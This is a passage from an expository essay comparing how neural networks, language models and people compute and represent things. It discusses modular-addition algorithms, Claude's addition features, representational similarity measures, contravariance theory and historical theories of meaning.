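- cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
- sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

For 36 and 30, the first line gives 0.769 − 0.034 = 0.735 and the second gives 0.637 + 0.041 = 0.678. The point (0.735, 0.678) is at 42.7°, the angle for 7.

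The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points, which is (−0.884, −0.346). All pairs that add up to 7 have midpoints on a single line through the center of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 4, for instance, is on the same line but on the other side of the center. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, and it can do this approximately with absolute values. If the midpoint is (*x*, *y*), it computes

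- α = |*x*| − |*y*| = 0.884 − 0.346 = 0.538
- β = (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2 = (1.230 − 0.538)/√2 = 0.489

The point (0.538, 0.489) is at 42.2°, and the nearest number on the circle is again 7. Real networks use a more complicated version of this step. A network with rectifiers can easily compute absolute values, because |*x*| = *r*(*x*) + *r*(−*x*), but multiplying two inputs is harder.

Both methods then give every possible answer *c* a score, and the highest score wins:

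- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), approximately

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the center. It is 0.95 for 36 and 30 but only 0.03 for 36 and 7, which are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is so close to the center that a little noise could move it to the wrong line.

### The claim that these are two algorithms

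Zhong and colleagues concluded in 2023 that networks trained on the same data can learn qualitatively different algorithms. They compared two kinds of one-layer transformer, one with ordinary learned attention and one whose attention was fixed so that it weighted both numbers equally. They identified the first as a clock and the second as a pizza, using two measures:

| Measure | What it captures | Fixed attention ("pizza") | Learned attention ("clock") |
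|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Whether small changes to either number's representation affect the scores alike | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | How little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the numbers | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The results fit the formulas. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, while in the clock formula the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The pizza score also depends on the difference between the numbers being added.

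When the researchers kept only one of the fixed-attention network's circles, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed at particular differences between the two inputs. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%, compared with 100% for the learned-attention network. As the researchers gradually changed the amount of learned attention, the networks' behavior shifted fairly sharply from one kind to the other, although some networks seemed to mix both methods.

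### One shape in both networks

Two papers with overlapping authors challenged this conclusion in 2025. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a "clock" and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the units in the first layer after attention by frequency and examined the shape of each group's states. In both networks the shape was nearly a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. This is the shape of the pizza's midpoints. A clock that had already added the angles should have produced a circle.

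Their explanation starts from the total input that each unit receives before its activation function. This is close to the sum of two waves, one for each number:

*N*(*a*, *b*) = cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ determine where each wave peaks. If φ = ψ, the formula becomes

*N*(*a*, *b*) = cos φ (cos *wa* + cos *wb*) − sin φ (sin *wa* + sin *wb*)

All units with the same frequency are then weighted sums of the same two quantities, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the group's states form a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the group needs four quantities (cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*), and its states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that these are the two possibilities under their assumptions, including that both phases have the same distribution.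 The clock's circle is not possible, because cos(*wa* + *wb*) is not a sum of one wave in *a* and another in *b*.

The theorem gives a disc only when the phases match exactly. Even a small mismatch technically produces a torus, though a nearly flat one. Whether real networks have discs is therefore a matter of degree, and the researchers tested this on hundreds of networks.

A unit with equal phases responds most strongly when *a* and *b* are close together on the circle. Most units in both kinds of transformer responded this way. The researchers compared the distributions of these peaks using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. It was about 0.03 between the two transformers, but 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and a third design, which received the two numbers' representations side by side and learned a torus.

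They also counted holes to tell the shapes apart. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. The transformers mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles later, while the side-by-side design went from a torus to a circle. The method can miss a small hole, so some of the later "discs" were probably circles.

The two measures from 2023 still gave somewhat different results for the two transformers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed them over every combination of inputs and answers and found that neither measure reliably distinguished the transformers. They suggest that the measures mainly reflect how closely the phases match. But the discrepancy between the two kinds of transformer was 0.77 on gradient symmetricity and 0.21 on distance irrelevance, so their conclusion that the transformers are very close under all metrics seems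 too strong. They also found a few units in the learned-attention networks that responded to the sum of the angles, so these networks may implement a small part of the clock algorithm.

### A common algorithm at a higher level

The other paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes a single procedure that covers clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. The procedure is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

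Since 59 is prime, a network can't split the problem into exact remainders like this. But each frequency can still narrow down the answer. The fixed-attention network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used frequencies 17, 3 and 44, which place the numbers around the circle in different orders. If the correct answer is 7, its closest rivals are different on each circle:

| Frequency | Nearest neighbors of 7 |
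|---|---|
| 17 | 0 and 14 |
| 3 | 27 and 46 |
| 44 | 3 and 11 |

On any one circle, 7 scores 1.0 under the clock formula and its neighbors score 0.994. If we add the scores from all three circles, 7 gets 3 and every other number gets less than 2. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

They accept that networks can compute the individual features in very different ways. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a network of links by visiting all the nearest points before moving further out. Programmers can implement it with different data structures and still be using the same algorithm.

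### What the disagreement was about

Both sides used the same task and some of the same trained networks, so the data were not in dispute. One factual disagreement was whether a transformer with learned attention adds the angles before its first layer of rectifiers. The 2025 results indicate that it mostly doesn't. The disagreement came partly from the 2023 measures, which picked up a difference that can arise without two separate algorithms.

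Whether the two designs share an algorithm also depends on the level of description. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count even the side-by-side network as using the same class of solution, since a linear map can flatten the torus into the disc. But no map can turn the disc back into the torus, because the disc gives 36 + 30 and 30 + 36 the same state, while the torus gives them different states. The two designs therefore have the same algorithm if that only requires narrowing down the answer on several circles, but not if it requires translation in both directions.

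For the evidential claim, the better description is whichever predicts what we want to know. We can use the common algorithm to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will learn for a larger modulus. The difference between a disc and a torus is more useful for predicting which sums the network will get wrong under noise, because the disc puts pairs of numbers from opposite sides of the circle close to its center and the torus doesn't.

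### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In large language models, researchers can trace only part of the computation, so the choice of description matters even more. Anthropic's researchers broke down the states of Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", patterns of activity that they label by the inputs that activate them. To label the addition features, they recorded when each one was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The two paths behind Claude's answer to 36 + 59 run as follows:

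1. **Rough path:** features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92".
2. **Last-digit path:** a feature for a second number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers suggest that Claude described carrying the 1 instead because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

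At a coarse level, Claude resembles the child who carries, because both get the last digit from a memorized table of one-digit sums. To get the tens digit, the child keeps track of a carried 1, while Claude's rough path estimates the size of the whole sum. Either process could produce a wrong answer of 85, if the child forgot to carry or Claude's estimate was too low. Telling the two apart would require looking at more errors or at the internal states.

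The last-digit feature was active outside written sums too, in a list of citations where the model predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is fairly good evidence that the model reuses one step of its addition procedure in quite different settings.

### A bag of heuristics

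Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single units in four language models with downloadable weights, including Llama 3 8B. They found that about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic in its middle and later layers. Many of these units follow simple rules. One responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, for example, and others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, each relevant unit slightly raises the score of 158, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

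The researchers assigned 91% of the important units to a type of rule. They tested the rules by switching off all the units of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They conclude that the models combine a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorizing every answer or following a robust algorithm.

The model usually had no shortage of relevant heuristics when it gave a wrong answer. On average, it had more of them than when it answered correctly, but together they supported the right answer slightly less.

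Whether this counts as an algorithm again depends on the description. In Goodfire's account of a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, numbers are placed on circles according to their remainders. A unit that responds to one position on such a circle would look, by itself, like a heuristic for numbers with a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as only part of the mechanism, but the two accounts may partly describe the same computation at different scales. Claude's two paths also combine a range with a last digit.

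We could describe all of these systems as using several partial clues and picking the answer that fits them best. But this description is so general that it also covers how a detective solves a case, and we could not use it to predict which sums a system gets wrong.

### Symbols, words and code

A single model might also use different procedures for the same sum, depending on its format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the most important units for each format, then took the units common to all three formats.

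The models kept nearly all their ability to add and subtract when the researchers preserved enough of these shared units and replaced the activity of all other units in the later layers with averages. Disabling the shared units quickly damaged performance, while disabling the same number of random units did little. This experiment left the attention mechanism and the earlier layers intact, so it doesn't show that the models read the three formats in the same way. Naganna and colleagues cite other work in which a pathway that carries the numbers to the final position in simple sums failed on word problems and code.

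Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the activity of the shared units from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random units corrected almost none. They take this to mean that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit. However, the copied units are in layers where the answer is already taking shape, so the copy may have simply delivered the finished answer. The result shows that the formats share a late stage, but it is weaker evidence that they share the earlier steps.

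Only 54% of the shared units for addition belonged to exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 31%. Partial agreement was much more common. So the same model seems to use largely the same units for all three formats, with roles that only partly match.

### How people add

People add in several ways, so there is no single human procedure to compare with the model's. An adult adding 36 and 59 mentally might picture the columns and carry, add the tens and ones separately, add 50 to 36 and then add 9, or add 60 and subtract 1. With small numbers, children may count up from the larger one or remember the answer, and the same child can switch between these methods.

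The psychologist Robert Siegler showed in 1987 that averages can easily hide this variety. Children's average solution times fit a model in which they always counted up from the larger number, but the children reported doing so on well under half of the problems. The model predicted their times well when they reported counting up and poorly when they reported another method. Self-reports can be wrong, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 was, but here the solution times supported them.

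A defender of the constitutive claim can require only the same general kind of process, as with the birdwatchers, so that a child who adds in two ways still has one concept of a sum. But if that kind is broad enough to include all the normal human methods, the defender needs a reason to exclude Claude's method, which combines an estimate with an exact last digit. It isn't enough that people don't add that way, because people's own methods also differ from one another.

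### Comparing computations over time

So far the comparisons have mostly been between states at particular stages. Some networks, like brains, take in information over time and change their state from moment to moment. For these, mathematicians have an exact definition of sameness. Suppose one system moves from state *x* to *f*(*x*) at each step, and another moves from *y* to *g*(*y*). They are topologically conjugate if there is a one-to-one relabeling *h* of their states such that

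*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) for every *x*

Taking a step and then relabeling gives the same result as relabeling and then taking a step. The relabeling and its reverse must also be continuous. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) treat this relationship as a formal version of "the same computation".

It is hard to search through all possible relabelings, so researchers often use a shortcut called dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has two main steps:

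1. For each system, fit a table of weights that predicts the next set of measurements from the current set. The measurements usually include recent states as well as the present one. Call the two tables **F** and **G**.
2. Find the rotation or reflection **Q** that brings **QFQ**⁻¹ as close as possible to **G**. The remaining difference is the DSA distance.

Two systems that go around the same circle at 10° and 20° per step trace the same shape, but DSA gives them different tables. In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested this advantage on networks trained on different parts of a larger task. Networks trained on more of the parts should have resembled a fully trained network more closely. Of the three measures tested, only DSA found the expected order; the other two compared only the shapes of the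 paths.

But a DSA distance doesn't show whether two systems are conjugate. Suppose a system halves *x* and quarters *y* at each step. Described with *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *y*, the same system turns *u* into *u*/2 − *v*/4 and *v* into *v*/4. The squared weights add up to 0.3125 in the first description and 0.375 in the second. Rotations and reflections never change this total, so the DSA distance between these two descriptions of one system is not zero. Godara and colleagues show that the opposite mistake is also possible, because some systems match perfectly under a rotation even though no relabeling connects them.

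Their alternative considers only alignments that come from an actual relabeling of states. It identified matching systems that DSA missed in their tests, but they had given it a family of relabelings that included the right one. Researchers comparing a brain with a network would have to guess the family, and the same problem arises with alignment maps in causal abstraction.

DSA has also revealed several ways of adding. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes 90 networks that received three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and had to report whether their sum was divisible by 3. In one solution, the network's activity cycled continuously and each number shifted the cycle by a fixed amount. In another, the activity settled into one of six resting states arranged in a hexagon, and each number moved it around the hexagon. Other networks used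 a grid or a line of resting states. The cycling solution occupied a separate region on a map of DSA distances.

Given the problems with DSA, that map alone wouldn't prove that these are different computations. Conjugacy does separate the cycling network from the hexagon, at least while no numbers are coming in. If *x* is a resting state, then *f*(*x*) = *x*, so *g*(*h*(*x*)) = *h*(*x*), and the matching state in the other network must also be at rest. A network that keeps cycling has no resting state to match the ones in the hexagon. But both networks keep a running total by moving around a loop, and the constant motion may not matter to someone who wants to know whether they add by counting around in threes.

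## Whether hard tasks force networks to share their inner stages

Testing whether three small numbers add up to a multiple of 3 is an easy task, and networks solve it in several ways. Harder tasks may have fewer solutions. If only one series of inner stages could solve a task, two networks with the same final representation would also have produced it in the same way. The constitutive and evidential claims would still differ in principle, but in practice nobody would find a machine with the right final representation and the wrong process.

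### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this idea the contravariance principle. For networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. For example, a network that only has to tell day from night could use average brightness, the color of the sky or lit windows. If it also has to name a thousand kinds of object in any light, far fewer arrangements of its units will work.

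The principle could explain some surprising results in neuroscience. Networks trained to recognize objects, and never to imitate a brain, develop states from which a linear map can predict brain recordings. Networks that recognize objects better also tend to predict the recordings better, and their early, middle and late layers tend to match early, middle and late brain areas.

In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi mathematically define the difficulty of a task and the number of its solutions, which Cao and Yamins had not done, and prove two main results. They compare networks by the total input to each unit before the activation function is applied. In a linear match, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's totals into the other's without losing information. In a unit-by-unit match, each unit's total is a fixed multiple of its partner's in the other network.

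Networks that match unit by unit normally also match linearly. The reverse is not generally true, as in the example of networks A and B with the four animals, but it holds under the conditions of the first theorem. If two networks match linearly at two adjacent layers, the units used for the task in the earlier layer must match one by one.

### Why the bends have to line up

The proof relies on the rectifier's bend at zero, where its output stops being flat and starts to rise. Suppose one layer of a network has two units with totals *x* and *y*, and a second network has totals *x* + *y* and *y* − *x*. The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees and stretched, so the two layers have a perfect linear match. The table shows what the rectifiers do as *x* rises and *y* stays at 1.

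| *x* | Original: *r*(*x*), *r*(*y*) | Rotated copy: *r*(*x* + *y*), *r*(*y* − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
| −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |

In the original, the first output is flat until *x* = 0 and then rises, while the second never changes, so any weighted sum of the two can bend only at *x* = 0. In the copy, the outputs bend at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, so any weighted sum is straight at *x* = 0. A linear map between the next layers can stretch or shift these graphs, but it can't move a bend, and it can't remove one without losing information. If the next layers use these bends, no linear map can match them.

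If two networks match at both layers, they must bend along the same lines. Each line is where a unit's total is zero. Two totals that are zero along the same line are multiples of each other, so their units are partners.

This argument fails if the inputs to each unit all fall on one side of its bend. If *x* were always between 1 and 2 and *y* between 3 and 4, all four totals would be positive and the rectifiers would change nothing. Both layers would then match linearly even though the units were still rotated. Yamins and Nayebi therefore count a unit as used only if inputs fall on both sides of its bend and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight.

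This also gives a measure of difficulty. Let *d* be the number of units in the layer, and let *m* be the fewest units a network of that design can use to solve the task. At least *m*/*d* of the first network's units must then have partners. In a layer of 1,000 units, at least 70% must have partners if the task requires 700 units, and at least 2% if it requires 20.

Even a perfect unit-by-unit match doesn't guarantee a high RSA score. If one network has fifty copies of a unit for size and another has only one, both have the same kinds of unit, but size counts for much more in the first network's distances. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing such redundancy before comparing geometries.

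### How a match spreads backwards

The second theorem assumes a linear match only at the last stage. The values there are weighted sums of bent functions from the layer below. If neither network has redundant units, almost always only one set of bent functions adds up to those values, so the two networks' units in that layer must correspond. Those units' totals are also weighted sums of bent functions from the layer before, so the argument repeats. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

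The theorem has to exclude redundant units because their bends can cancel. For any total *t*, *r*(*t*) − *r*(−*t*) = *t*, so a network could pass *t* through two extra units without changing it. Yamins and Nayebi require "minimal" networks, which rules out most such cancellations. They prove that the remaining exceptions would have probability zero if the weights were random. But training doesn't pick weights at random, and they leave open whether it could favor the exceptions.

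Real networks also match only approximately. In the approximate version of the theorem, a mismatch can grow by some factor with each layer back. If the factor were 2 at each of ten layers, a small mismatch at the end could be 1,024 times larger at the beginning, and the guarantee depends on the square of that number. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the factors for real networks, so it is unclear how far back the guarantee extends from a good match at the last stage.

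The match also has to hold for more than a handful of inputs. Networks C and D, which compute "small bird or large fish", give identical answers for the four animals, but they bend along different lines and disagree about a blurry picture. The proofs require a match over a continuous range of states, so C and D don't contradict the theorem. The equal-function networks of Braun and colleagues don't contradict it either, since most had no activation functions and the others had redundant units.

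Yamins and Nayebi suggest that good performance on a hard task is ultimately enough to force a match between units. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, which requires the networks' values to match at the last stage. Good performance doesn't guarantee that match, since two networks can both classify 90% of photographs correctly and still get different photographs wrong.

### Which conditions real systems meet

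The theorems are most useful for comparing two networks with similar designs and the same task. The match between a person and a machine, which matters most for human concepts, is a much harder case.

| Condition | Two language models | A language model and a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Few redundant units | Possible, but nobody has measured it | Possible, but nobody has measured it |
| A hard task that both solve | Plausible, since both predict text | Doubtful, since the brain does much else |
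| Units with bends that later stages use | Plausible in some parts of each layer | Unclear, since neurons are not simple rectifiers |
| Corresponding stages | Roughly true of similar transformers | Doubtful |

On redundancy, Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger language models keep improving as developers add data and computing power, which suggests that the extra units are useful. This is some evidence that *m*/*d* is not tiny, but it doesn't show it is close to 1. They recommend measuring the ratio by removing units or by retraining networks with narrower layers. For brains, they speculate that evolution favors minimal solutions because these save energy.

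In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Linear matches can spread backwards through this stream, but its individual units don't have to correspond. The theory predicts matching units only in the feed-forward part of each layer, where the activation functions are, and it predicts a similar correspondence between attention mechanisms. A researcher who compared single units in the residual stream might therefore find no match even if the theory were right.

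### The zipper pattern in image networks

The paper contains no new experiments, but it presents a result from Thobani and colleagues, who trained copies of an image network from different random starting weights. A linear map could predict one copy's states from another's quite well before each activation function, but much less well after it. The match recovered at the next layer.

Yamins and Nayebi take the drop in match after each activation function as a sign that the networks use the function's nonlinearity. The drop also seems to show that many units did not match one to one. If a unit's total input were always a positive multiple of its partner's, the rectifier would preserve that relationship and the match would not get worse. The networks shared a good deal at each layer but appear to have fallen well short of the theorem's ideal case.

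The paper also cites work by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks. In that work, harder tasks led separately trained networks to change state over time in more similar ways, even as their weights became more different. This fits the contravariance principle better because it compares tasks of different difficulty.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed more broadly that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things, and the hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as different shadows of the same world.

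"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that networks converge on similar representations partly because few representations can serve many tasks at once, an idea known as the contravariance principle. It also argues that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation and that training favors simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that performed well on more tasks resembled each other more closely. They then compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures in the image network and the ten nearest captions in the language model, and counted how many items appeared in both lists. Better language models shared more neighbors with the image networks. But the shared fraction reached only 0.16, fewer than two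 neighbors out of ten, compared with roughly 0.01 expected by chance with about 1,000 pairs. They left open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

If this convergence were complete, it would support the sufficiency argument more than the claim that the process must be shared. An image network starts from pixels and a language model starts from words, so their first steps can't be the same. A perfect match between their later states would show that different earlier computations can produce the same representation. The contravariance theorems concern networks that solve the same task, so they don't imply that the earlier stages of these two networks would match as well.

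### Later tests of convergence

Three studies from 2026 suggest that networks share less than the original results implied. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance. Unrelated states look more alike when each contains more numbers, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions among the pictures and measuring how much similarity remained.

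The correction lowered the correlation between language models' skill and their centered kernel alignment (CKA) with image networks from 0.86 to 0.45. CKA measures overall similarity and is closely related to RSA. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbors, its correlation with skill stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that performance is linked to similarity only on the nearest-neighbor measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items are neighbors, but not in the distances between them.

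However, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even this agreement is coarse. The neighbor score between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to choose from to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest items to a picture of a car may be the only other cars. In a large one, the image network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car. Agreement between two image networks stayed stable as the collection grew, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

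Models' representations can differ in their details even when the models receive the same kind of input. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models on the same sentences. The models' rankings of the distances between sentences had a correlation of about 0.53 across all pairs, but about 0.10 when only the closest neighbors counted. Agreement was also lower among sentences with the same grammatical form (0.33) than across a mixed set (0.48).

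These results matter for human concepts because many concepts depend on fine distinctions. The results also limit what we can conclude about such networks from the contravariance theorems, which assume a nearly exact linear match. Coarse agreement doesn't establish such a match, though a low RSA score doesn't rule one out.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that representations of text, images, sounds and brain activity share a geometry, but they reject the conclusion that it captures a fundamental level of reality. The shared geometry might instead come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. The second and third explanations would not count against the narrower claim that machines share human concepts, but a geometry that came only from the algorithms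 would be weaker evidence for it.

### Numbers in different kinds of models

Number representations can be compared more precisely, because researchers can specify exactly which property they are looking for. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for each word or number it can read. In every system they tested, the embeddings of successive numbers contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps. The same patterns appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no network.

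A repeating pattern doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the corresponding remainder. Suppose a single unit represents the numbers 0 to 7 in one of two ways:

| Code | Even numbers (0, 2, 4, 6) | Odd numbers (1, 3, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 |
| Second | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |

In both codes, the average for odd numbers is 1 higher than for even numbers, so the pattern that repeats every two steps is equally strong. A threshold of 0.5 separates odd from even in the first code, but no threshold does so in the second.

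Fu and colleagues found this difference in real networks trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text (words or parts of words). A linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer and 78 on a modern recurrent network, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, the probe did no better than chance, although the LSTM's ten-step pattern was stronger than the transformer's. When the researchers replaced each number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies, a transformer still learned the repeating patterns, but the probes fell to chance.

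The models could learn readable remainders from either ordinary text or addition problems. They learned them from addition only when the numbers were long enough to be processed in several pieces. The models then had to compute each piece of the answer as a remainder after dividing by 1,000, which produced circular representations. When each number was a single piece, several strategies worked, and what the models learned depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. This supports the contravariance principle, because the harder version of the task had fewer solutions.

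The study mainly shows that different learning histories can lead to the same kind of representation. It shows less about upstream computation, because a model simply looks up an embedding in a table.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) examines a later stage, after a model has worked out the answer to an arithmetic problem. The researchers gave Google's Gemma4-12B problems such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, either as text or as a picture, and used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control its answer. The model used different directions for text and pictures. When the researchers reused the directions from one format in the other, they recovered only 53.2% of the intervention's effect. Applying a rotation and a single change of scale raised this to 91.4%.

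The two formats therefore have a good linear match within this part of the model's state. The match reflects more than the model being about to write the same digit, because changing some of the directions had almost no effect on that digit but often changed the one after it. The model reached these matching states from pixels in one case and from text in the other, so at least its early steps differed. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which require a match across a whole layer and compare two networks on the same inputs.

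### Models that agree on problems they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that language models can share representations without reasoning in the same way. They tested 16 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Their main comparisons used centered kernel alignment (CKA) on 14 of the models.

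| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. The contravariance principle is about different solutions to a hard task, and models that fail a problem have not found a solution, so this result does not clearly contradict it. In mathematics, however, the models were more alike on problems that most of them solved (0.89 against 0.76), which is closer to what the principle predicts. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic has few correct algorithms, whereas other subjects allow several lines of reasoning. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing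 the result.

Usama and Chang place the "decision" at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The models' layers were similar before that point but not after it. If this is right, two models can encode a problem in similar ways and then use that encoding differently. That would not refute the second theorem, under which a match spreads backwards from the last stage, not forwards from an early one. The figure of 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

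The high score for untrained models suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture, not from training. Some of it may also be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe, since each layer of these models has more units than the test had problems.

Usama and Chang also removed the part of each model's state that best predicted whether its answer would be correct. This changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. They conclude that the models share this information without using it, but a model can work out an answer without representing whether that answer will be correct. The probe used to predict correctness was also weak. On a different model, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

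These measurements don't show the steps a model took to solve a problem. Low similarity in late layers could come from different reasoning, different encodings of the same steps, or preparing the answer in different vocabularies. Usama and Chang predict that formal logic will behave like mathematics. A stronger test of contravariance would check whether the units inside two models' feed-forward layers correspond on logic problems that both models solve, since Yamins and Nayebi expect a match in those units.

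## Whether the history of learning matters

Even if a hard task forced two systems to share every inner stage, they could have acquired those stages in different ways. One might have learned about dogs from labeled photographs and the other from years of living with dogs. Some philosophers make the constitutive claim that a state's past helps determine what it means, whatever the state does now. The evidential claim is that the past is only a clue to how a system will behave in untested situations.

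### What a state was selected to do

The philosopher Ruth Millikan set out the best-known historical theory in the 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. The theory starts from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is how past hearts helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can call it defective.

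Millikan applies the same idea to representations. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's account the state that triggers the snap means something like "food there", and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Learning can play the same role as natural selection. For example, a child keeps using the word "dog" in a certain way because that use has worked with dogs.

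Historical theories sometimes disagree about the same case. Karen Neander, another philosopher who ties meaning to selection, holds that the frog's state represents a small, dark, moving thing, so on her view the frog is right about the pellet. The same problem arises for a network trained only on photographs of real trees, because its history alone may not determine whether a state stands for trees or for tree-shaped things.

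The main attraction of these theories is that they explain error. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Millikan uses history to answer the puzzle about plus and quus. A male hoverfly intercepts females by following a simple rule: he turns through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across his eye. Some quus-like rule matches every turn his ancestors made and differs from the simple rule only at an angle that never came up. Millikan replies that the quus-like rule doesn't explain why the ancestors caught females, so the fly doesn't have the function of following it. A skeptic could still ask why the simple rule explains the past catches better when both rules fit all of them.

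For a network, training takes the place of selection, so a state's function depends on what the training rewarded. On Williams's account, it therefore matters whether a language model's training rewarded true answers or only probable ones.

Millikan's theory does not require a machine to have the *same* learning history as a person. A child learns about dogs from pets and corrections, and an image network learns from labels, but in both cases the training may have stabilized a response to dogs.

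*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on Shea's related theory, in which a state gets its function from learning and repeated success, and questions whether it makes sense to assess what a state represents apart from any specific task. This creates a difficulty for similarity scores, because a score computed from distances between photographs involves no such task.

### Swampman and a copied network

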